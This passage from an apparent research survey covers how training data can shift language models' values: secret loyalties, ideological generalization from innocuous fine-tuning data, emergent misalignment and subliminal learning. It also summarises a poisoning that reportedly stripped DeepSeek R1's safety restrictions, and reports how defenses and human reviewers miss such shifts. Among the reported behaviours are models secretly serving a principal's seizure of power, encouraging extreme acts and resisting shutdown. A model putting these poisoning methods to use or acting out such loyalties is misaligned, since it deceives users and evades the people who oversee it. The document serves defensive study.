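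The effect of context is a bigger problem for the definition. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) compared the choices five models made when answering a bare question with those they made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region were worth one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. All five models also favored countries in the Global South more when writing a video script than when answering a bare question.

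A defender who tested a model with bare questions before training and video scripts afterwards could therefore mistake the script's effect for poisoning. A "stable" value has to recur when someone asks again in the same kind of context, and a test for a shift has to use the same contexts before and after training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) allows for this variation by describing a model's values as a statistical distribution over many scenarios instead of a single fixed profile.

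### Attacks with other aims

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, distinguishes *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect with capability tests. Value-shifting attacks are a form of subversion, and the attacked model can do as well on those tests as it did before.

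Planted false facts change what a model reports as true. If the training data contain a false claim that a politician took bribes, the model may repeat the claim and rank the politician lower because of it. Correcting the claim in the prompt can show whether the attack also changed the model's values. If the low ranking disappears, the attack planted only a false fact, but if it remains, the attack probably changed a value too.

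Other attacks remove refusals. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Such a model answers requests it would otherwise refuse, but it may still describe the acts as harmful and advise against them. If it also recommends or defends them, its values have changed too. The distinction is not sharp, because refusing is itself a choice between options.

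The backdoors described earlier connect a fixed trigger to a fixed output, such as a sticker to the label "speed limit". Fendley and colleagues call these triggers and outputs "concrete". They use "meta" for those an attacker defines by a concept, such as any prompt about politics or any answer that contains an insult. A backdoor with a concrete output isn't a value-shifting attack, since the model produces that output regardless of the options it is given.

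Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study attacks that do qualify. These attacks make a model give negative answers whenever the prompt concerns a chosen topic, such as a particular politician. The attacker can't write all those answers in advance, so the model has to compose a fitting negative answer to each new question. Das and colleagues check that the model's abilities are intact using its score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.

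### Target, condition and visibility

An attack can give a model either a preference for one target, such as a president or a company, or a broad outlook, such as an ideology. A broad outlook affects answers on many contested subjects, while a preference for one target shows only when a question involves that target.

The shift can also be either always active or conditional. A conditional shift depends on something besides whether the topic is relevant, such as a password or the kind of person the user seems to be. A dislike of one politician counts as always active even though it appears only in conversations where that politician is relevant, because it can't be expressed elsewhere.

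For a conditional shift, the "many prompts" in the definition have to be prompts that meet the condition. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a certain politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user didn't hold such views, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 meets the condition, a defender who samples 1,000 conversations has about a 7% chance of seeing the behavior even once.

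Finally, attacks differ in whether they are visible in the data. Lamerton and Roger's training conversations contained the harmful encouragement. When they asked a language model to rate how concerning each conversation was, it identified poisoned ones even at a poison fraction of about 3%, though with lower precision than at higher fractions. The Reagan answers contained nothing that a similar judge could pick out. In the table, "visible" means that a reader could find the favored view in individual samples, whether or not the reader would consider those samples wrong.

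| Training data | Target or outlook | When active | Visible in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday answers by a model told to admire Reagan | One target | Always | No |
| Negative answers about a politician | One target | Always | Yes |
| Encouragement of extreme acts that benefit a politician | One target | Only with extremist users | Yes |
| Openly partisan articles | Broad outlook | Always | Yes |
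| Partisan articles that each contain a password | Broad outlook | Only with the password | Yes |
| A misaligned model's reasoning, minus the obvious signs | Broad outlook | Always | No |

The last row is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that don't mention it.

### Secret loyalties

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a *secret loyalty* if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and hasn't disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the *principal*, might be a government, a corporation or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is about the worst case, in which an attacker uses poisoned data to make advanced AI systems secretly loyal, and the systems then help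 the attacker seize power.

A secret loyalty has a single target, the principal. It can be active all the time or only when triggered by a password, and the data behind it may or may not be visible. The research agenda also distinguishes loyalties by the range of actions the model takes. At one extreme, a password makes the model insert a specific security flaw into a program. This serves the principal, but it's an ordinary backdoor with a fixed output and doesn't change the model's values. At the other extreme, the model judges for itself what would help the principal in any situation.

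*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this second kind, in which the attacker specifies a goal and leaves the behavior to the model. The model must represent who the principal is and what they want, recognize an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose a suitable action. Naming Reagan as a favorite requires none of this, and nobody yet knows whether harmless-looking data could produce a loyalty of this kind. An attacker with long-term plans also needs the loyalty to survive in later models. A loyal model would have to influence how developers train its successors, for example through their training data, and defenders can monitor the places where it could do this.

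Banerjee and Aarne rank three kinds of subversion by sophistication, from ideological bias to basic backdoors to sophisticated secret loyalties. They worry least about ideological bias because evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive topics. That is reasonable for a broad outlook that is always active, but less so for a preference about one obscure company, because evaluators would have to think to ask about that company.

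They regard secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat. At the time of writing, they judged that models couldn't yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might be able to in the near future. They add that the same poisoning technique might produce either a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on the model's capabilities. If so, a defender can't tell from the data alone how much harm it could do, because the same data might give one model a simple bias and lead a more capable one to scheme.

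The likely attackers include people with legitimate access. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, several states will probably have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to favor free markets and says so in its published specification. The company chose the data for this purpose, and the training changes the model's ranking but leaves its abilities intact. Even if critics object to the policy, this isn't an attack, because the company had the authority to make the change and disclosed it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly distinguishes loyalties that a company documents, which governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with, from secret ones, which call for technical defenses.

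The same training counts as an attack if an executive orders it and conceals it. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change violates integrity even when the person who ordered it has authority. They point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organizations. Das and colleagues also assume that the attacker is the model's builder and that the victims are its users.

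Next, suppose a developer hires people to compare answers, and most of them happen to belong to a small political party. They honestly choose the answers they think are better, and the model moves toward their views. The developer may have recruited badly, but nobody chose the data in order to shift the model, so this isn't an attack. It would be one if a contractor had secretly selected these raters for their politics, even though every rating would be the same and equally sincere. (Raters also disagree for ordinary reasons, so disagreement alone doesn't reveal such a plan.)

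A dataset can also shift values by accident, such as when training on economics changes a model's political leanings. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 found that it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins. If so, it wasn't an attack, but users would have seen the same behavior if someone had planned it.

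### Why the data can't settle intent

Imagine two developers who receive the same 10,000 answers in the same order. An activist chose the first set to change a model's politics, and a contractor chose the second for its clear writing. A training procedure $A$ turns a dataset $D$ and some random choices $s$ into a model:

$$\Theta = A(D, s)$$

With the same $D$ and the same $s$, the two developers get the same model. Any test of the data or the model therefore gives the same result in both cases, so it must misclassify either the activist's attack or the contractor's accident. A defender who believed that one in five such datasets was deliberate has no reason to change that estimate after inspecting the dataset.

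Data can still be evidence of intent in other cases. A strange password in hundreds of samples, always followed by praise for the same politician, is hard to explain as an accident. But an attacker can avoid leaving such evidence by using only data that an honest person might have collected. The defender then has to find out who supplied the data and who changed them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the records needed for this, including the source and date of web pages, the model that generated each synthetic sample, and every filter or edit.

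To decide whether a change is unwanted, a defender needs a standard that doesn't depend on intent, and the natural one is the behavior the developer intended. For a choice between $x$ and $y$ in context $c$, the developer can set an acceptable range:

$$a \le P_\Theta(x \succ y \mid c) \le b$$

A developer who wants a model to treat two parties evenly might accept one that favors a given party 45% to 55% of the time. If the model favors one party 70% of the time, the developer needs to fix it, whether the cause was an activist, a group of raters or an accident.

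Comparing a model only with its earlier version is a poor test for an attack on its values, because the earlier values may have been objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues found objectionable preferences in ordinary models, including a preference for AIs over humans in some of them. They also reduced one model's political bias by bringing its preferences closer to those of a citizens' assembly. A defender who treated every change as an attack would undo that improvement.

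Intended behavior is an incomplete standard because few developers have written down how often a chatbot should mention Ronald Reagan. It can also be controversial. Banerjee and Aarne note that people have incompatible ideas of political neutrality, so a developer who sets an acceptable range has already taken a position. If the builder is the attacker, the builder's private intentions can't serve as the standard, so outsiders have to judge the model by what the company has told the public.

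## Acceptable training data that shift values far beyond their subject

A developer can read and approve every sample in a dataset and still end up with a model whose values have changed. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers about subjects such as taxes, music or office policy. Nearly all the answers were factually defensible, but the fine-tuned models also answered differently on subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. The researchers call this *ideological generalization*.

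### Defensible answers about economics and music

The main experiment used 200 technical questions about economics, each with three answers. One answer reflects the view of economists who trust markets, another the view of economists who worry about market failures, and the third is a balanced textbook answer. For example, on the best tax base, the first answer favors taxing consumption, the second favors taxing capital income and wealth, and the third weighs efficiency against fairness. All the answers are written in dry academic prose and mention no parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The researchers reviewed every answer, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data.

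They trained a separate model on each set of answers. The balanced set is a control. If the model trained on it changed as much as the other two, the cause would be the economics questions or the academic tone rather than the political slant.

Another pair of datasets contains answers to 100 casual questions about music. The answers in one set favor country, those in the other favor pop, indie and hip-hop, and neither set discusses politics. Other datasets imitate commercial projects, such as a set of 50 answers about hiring and performance reviews in the voice of a consultant who stresses inclusion. One dataset contains deliberately false, pseudoscientific advice on food safety.

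### Breadth

To measure how far a shift spreads, a language model scores each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The shift on an ideological dimension $k$, for one prompt $p$, is the score after training minus the score before it:

$$\Delta_k(p)=S_k^{\text{after}}(p)-S_k^{\text{before}}(p)$$

Each $S_k$ is an average over several answers to the same prompt. Graham and colleagues then average the shift over all the prompts in a category. The *breadth* of the generalization is the range of categories in which this average differs significantly from zero.

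| Economics answers in training | Criminal justice | Environment | Cultural taste | Average of ten categories | Hobbies and practical skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Balanced | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

All three models shifted significantly in all ten categories. The last column is a check using questions that a political shift should hardly affect, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

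The balanced model moved slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1, which already leans left. Relative to the balanced model, the right-leaning data moved the average by 0.15 and the left-leaning data by 0.25.

Music preferences had a similar effect. The average shift was −0.22 for the model that learned to prefer country and +0.15 for its counterpart. The researchers also gave the models a German voting-advice questionnaire with 38 policy statements. GPT-4.1's agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, rose from 24% to 89% after training on the country-music answers.

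The scores don't depend much on the judge. Three other language models rescored the economics results, and the shifts they measured correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or higher. In a test without a judge, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. Before training, GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time. After training, the right-leaning economics model chose it 42% of the time, the balanced one 59% and the left-leaning one 86%.

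### Amplification

The second measure compares fine-tuning with prompting. The researchers put five training examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. The *amplification* in a category is the fine-tuned model's average shift minus the prompted model's:

$$A_k=\bar{\Delta}_k^{\text{trained}}-\bar{\Delta}_k^{\text{prompted}}$$

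Right-leaning examples shifted answers to new economics questions almost as much in the prompt (−0.21) as through fine-tuning (−0.26). But on criminal justice, the same kind of prompt moved answers to the left by 0.11, while fine-tuning moved them to the right by 0.31. The amplification, which is the fine-tuning shift minus the prompting shift, was therefore −0.42.

Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to predict the direction in which training will push a model. In their results, it worked better for the left-leaning data, where prompting produced an average shift of +0.15 across the ten categories and training produced +0.20. For the right-leaning data, the averages were about −0.01 and −0.20, so a developer relying on prompting would have expected almost no change outside economics.

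### Extreme answers and intact arithmetic

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts that invite hard-right views and 85 that invite hard-left views. A judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). They measured ability with GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems.

| Training data | Extremity, hard-right prompts | Extremity, hard-left prompts | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
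| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 94.6% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 94.1% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 94.8% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 94.5% |
| Preference for country music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 95.5% |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 | 94.9% |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 | 78.4% |

The right-leaning economics model attributed racial disparities mostly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. When prompted for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning one argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

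Slant can't explain all of the increase, because the balanced model scored as high on the hard-right prompts as the right-leaning one. Training on academic economics of any kind may make GPT-4.1 more likely to engage with such prompts. But when the researchers repeated the hard-right test with five answers per prompt, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-leaning one 0.40.

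These results break two of the six assumptions behind the classic defenses. Assumption 2 is that a defender can check whether a sample is wrong. The researchers had already checked these answers, and the ones that passed still shifted the model. Assumption 3 is that damage shows in measured performance. Suppose a defender applied RONI, the with-and-without comparison from spam filtering, to the whole country-music dataset and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy would rise by 0.9 percentage points, so the defender would keep the data that produced the most extreme right-wing answers in the table. The same test would reject the food advice, which lowered accuracy by 16.2 points and is the only one of these datasets with false content.

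### A second model, and generic data in the mix

Graham and colleagues repeated the training on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weight model from Google. The average shifts were in the same directions as before but smaller, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. Training on the balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the right-leaning result is unconvincing on its own. The results were clearer on the test without a judge, where Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 21% after right-leaning economics, 32% after balanced economics and 46% after left-leaning economics.

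Developers rarely train on only one narrow dataset, so the researchers also mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary requests about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning shift fell by half, to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning shift almost disappeared, averaging −0.02, and was significant only for the environment and for science and technology. GPT-4.1's original lean may explain the difference, since the right-leaning data ran counter to it. A defender can't count on generic data to remove a shift that agrees with a model's existing tendencies.

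### Insecure code and old bird names

Graham and colleagues built on a discovery by Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, with answers that contain security flaws. The trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that two controls in the original study, secure code and insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect.

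Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a reviewer who removes only the obvious errors would leave the more harmful answers in the data.

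Showing a model insecure code in its prompt doesn't have the same effect as fine-tuning it on that code. Graham and colleagues compared the two on eight questions, scoring how aligned the answers were from 0 to 100. The prompted model averaged 94 and the fine-tuned one 88. The largest gap was on a question about the model's wish, where the prompted model scored 98 and the fine-tuned one 66.

Assumption 2 still helps a defender in those cases, because a security scanner could catch many of the flawed programs and a doctor could catch bad medical advice. It helps less in a second 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, because the training answers were real bird names, though a birdwatcher might call them dated. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird species with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds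 of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model then took on a broad 19th-century persona, which showed in its answers to questions on other subjects, such as which inventions would most change everyday life in the next twenty years. The study used lists of modern bird names for comparison.

The effect varies by model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that the original study found a much weaker persona in one open-weight model and no significant effect in another, Qwen3-8B. In their own tests on two small models, training on 600 examples with old names produced the persona in at most 10% of answers, though adding clean bird names made the persona far more common.

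### Why narrow data have broad effects

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write the training data, and then writes as that author on every subject. A language model learns from text by many different people, so one can picture its answers as a weighted mixture:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a w_a\,P(y\mid x,a)$$

Here $y$ is an answer to the prompt $x$, $a$ is a kind of author, and $w_a$ is the weight the model gives to that kind. Suppose conservative authors recommend longer prison sentences 80% of the time and other authors 20%. If conservative authors have a weight of 30%, the model recommends longer sentences 38% of the time. If training on economics answers raises that weight to 90%, the model recommends them 74% of the time, even though no training sample mentioned prisons.

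This would explain why the educational framing mattered in the insecure-code study, since a teacher who demonstrates a flaw is a different kind of author from a programmer who hides one. It also fits the answers Graham and colleagues read from the right-leaning economics model, which took up race science when the prompt presented it academically but resisted conspiracy theories, as some professors might.

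There is also evidence from inside the models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and artificially strengthened each one to see its effect. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

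A second explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues argued this in 2026 in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A toy calculation shows how it could work. Suppose a model has to change its answers to medical questions by 1 unit, and can do so through a broad feature with strength 2, which is active on all subjects, or a medical feature with strength 0.5. Training usually favors small adjustments, so it looks for the smallest weights $w_b$ and $w_m$ that satisfy

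$$2w_b+0.5w_m=1$$

The smallest sum of squares comes from $w_b$ = 0.47 and $w_m$ = 0.12. The broad feature then supplies 0.94 of the change, and this part also applies to every other subject. Confining the change to medicine would require $w_b$ = 0 and $w_m$ = 2, which makes the sum of squares 17 times as large. Nothing in a purely medical dataset favors that solution, but generic data would, because they penalize changes on other subjects.

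The two explanations are compatible, since the strong, broad feature could be a persona. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. They concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They argue that the spread depends on how similar the original model's representation of a new prompt is to its representations of the training prompts. If $h(x)$ is the model's internal activity at the end of a prompt and $\mu$ is the average of that activity over the training prompts, the distance is

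$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

They computed this distance before training for 822 chat prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Then they trained six models on insecure code or bad advice, in twelve combinations, and had a language model rate the answers for evil. Answers tended to be rated more evil the closer the prompt was to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They report the best-performing layer of each network, which makes the result look somewhat stronger, but many other layers showed the same pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

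To test the persona account, Li and colleagues prompted four models to be evil. If fine-tuning merely switched on an evil persona, prompting and fine-tuning should produce similar patterns. The average correlation with distance was −0.08 for the prompted models and −0.75 for the same models after training on insecure code. But the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model, Olmo 3.1, the correlation was equally strong with either method. The test is therefore evidence against a single persona that applies equally everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a persona whose strength varies with the subject.

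Whatever the mechanism, the spread can be quite regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or excessively flattering answers in one domain and measured how often they did so in others. The two rates roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(\hat{p}_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat{p}_{\text{in}})$$

where $\hat{p}_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain, $\hat{p}_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in the other domain, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\alpha$ = −0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.8, for instance, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time, and at 84% the second figure would be 62%. Much the same line often fitted different models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along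 the line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place. Updating only the last few layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice, but not for flattery.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the cause of broad generalization as contested, and Graham and colleagues don't settle it for ideology. Some of the evidence may also be fragile. Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless samples were enough to restore a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalized, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior.

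### Would a reviewer notice the slant?

Someone who read all 200 right-leaning economics answers would surely see that they favor markets. The slant in the music data is recognizable too. Six language models from different companies sorted the music answers and the forced-choice test options into left and right without seeing the researchers' labels, and agreed with those labels 92% of the time. So a reviewer who reads the whole dataset looking for a slant has a good chance of finding one.

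The reviewer would then have to decide whether the slant is a problem. A bank may want market-oriented answers about finance, and an employer may want a human-resources assistant that stresses inclusion. Neither has asked for a model with different views on criminal justice, but the reviewer would have to predict that side effect to object to the data.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can predict a dataset's side effects. Machine learning researchers looked at datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking samples and predicted which of eight behaviors each would cause, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. They saw ten samples at first and could open the rest. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets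 caused several of the behaviors. The datasets came from a search for side effects that are hard to predict, so reviewers might do better on typical data. The paper also cites a case from outside experiments, in which a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

A frontier language model did better on the same task, scoring 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was true of 67% of the datasets. When only the behavior each dataset was designed to cause counted as correct, the language model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In a harder version, a language model named four possible side effects for each dataset without a list to choose from. For 19% of the whole collection, none of the four matched. A reviewer could use such guesses to decide what to test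 after training, but every dataset in these tests had a side effect, so the tests could not measure a false positive rate.

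## Traits carried by training data that never mention them

In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires its teacher's trait from data in which readers can't find the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this in *Subliminal Learning* in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The slant in Graham and colleagues' economics answers was different, because a patient reader could have found it.

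### Preferences in lists of numbers

The best-known demonstration uses only numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it as follows:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
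3. Train a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists without mentioning the animal.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Before training, it named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt (a standing instruction), depending on the training settings. Students of teachers that favored cats sometimes answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", so they learn more than a single word.

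Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer programs or step-by-step reasoning, and a student could inherit misaligned behavior as well as a favorite animal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the numbers by using a language model as a judge and by showing the numbers to a model in its prompt, but neither method identified it. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, as did changing the student model. Qwen learned almost nothing from numbers written by GPT-4o.

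### Why a copy moves toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start with the same parameters as their teacher. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as showing that one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher in parameter space, whatever the data are about.

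A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's parameters, with $\Delta$ small. Let $J$ be the table of slopes that gives how fast each output changes with each parameter for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student reduces half the squared difference with one step of learning rate $\eta$, its parameters change by

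$$\delta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta$$

and its movement in the teacher's direction is

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two outputs differ. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking a gradient step on some loss, then $\Delta$ points in a direction that lowers that loss, and the student's step lowers it too.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. It outputs the number $a+b$, and its fondness for owls is $b$. The teacher has $a$ = 0 and $b$ = 1, so it outputs 1. The student outputs 0, and one training step toward the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves both its parameters to 0.1. It is now slightly fond of owls, although it was trained only on a number. If it trains until its output matches the teacher's, both parameters reach 0.5, and it has half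 the teacher's fondness. But a model of a different design might output $a-b$. The same training step would lower its $b$ to −0.1 and make it less fond of owls.

The theorem covers a single step, but training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as a local statement, which doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether they do, using another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The teacher was a small network that learned to read handwritten digits. It had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting parameters then learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

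The student never trained on a digit, but it classified 55.3% of them correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have taught it digits. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, a 2026 analysis of the same effect, finds that this alignment weakens when the extra outputs are few compared with the network's internal dimensions. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component the two gradients shared, accuracy fell to 10.1%, and the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

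Gradient clipping and robust aggregation would have little signal to act on here, because the part of the update that taught digits made up, on average, less than 1% of the update's length. The rest served the task the student was supposed to learn.

### Four explanations

The theorem doesn't explain how a language model's preference for owls affects the digits it writes. Researchers have proposed four explanations, some of which are compatible with each other.

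The first is *token entanglement*, which Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025. A token is a word or a fragment of one. To score each possible next token, a language model multiplies its internal state by that token's vector. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap. Suppose the vector for "owl" is (1, 0) and the vector for "087" is (0.8, 0.6). Adding (1, 0) to the internal state raises the score of "owl" by 1 and the score of "087" by 0.8. A teacher model that favors owls would therefore write "087" a little more often, and a student model that learned to write "087" would become more likely to write "owl".

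Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training only on tokens that weren't entangled with the animal, and the preference still transferred. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that if the training merely made the word "cat" more likely, the student should also say "cat" when asked for its least favorite animal, and it never does.

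Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, the positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Training on these tokens alone preserves the transfer, and ignoring them weakens it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how concentrated the signal is by comparing each token's probability under biased and neutral prompts. On average, the five most affected tokens in each answer accounted for 67% of the total difference in data from owl-loving teachers and 71% in data from teachers prompted to be malicious. A defender has to know the trait to find those tokens. Egan and colleagues make this objection to all the earlier countermeasures. Their own method, STIFLE, looks for an unknown trait in the changes to the student's parameters.

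Blank and colleagues offer an account of how the student learns the trait. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. They argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like one. If $h(x)$ is the original model's internal activity on a request $x$, the teacher's vector is the average change that the prompt causes:

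$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x\text{ with the trait prompt})-h(x\text{ with a neutral prompt})\big]$$

The student's vector is the average change in its activity from before to after training, measured with a neutral prompt both times. It pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's vector. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector from the teacher's activity while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the change along the student's vector after training, the student lost more than half of its preference.

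The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers compared how often Qwen named the animal when they added the vector directly with how often a trained student named it, and found a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and the students didn't learn those preferences either. The account also explains why the student has to be a copy of the teacher. Different models represent the same preference with different vectors, and steering a model called OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written.

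Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with part of this. When they added a steering vector to the teacher, training changed the student in a similar direction. When they gave the teacher a prompt instead, they found no such resemblance at any layer, although the preference transferred at least as well. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups built their vectors. Blank and colleagues used the trait prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to learn a steering vector directly from the prompted teacher's numbers.

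Their other experiment tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for example, because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama. At least part of the signal therefore seems to come from chance features of a particular model's weights. A reviewer who looks for meaningful patterns in the numbers would miss that part.

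The last explanation, *log-linearity*, comes from Aden-Ali and colleagues' *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). It assumes that a model's log-probabilities are approximately linear in the following sense:

$$\log p(y\mid x,s)\approx\psi(s)\cdot\varphi(x,y)$$

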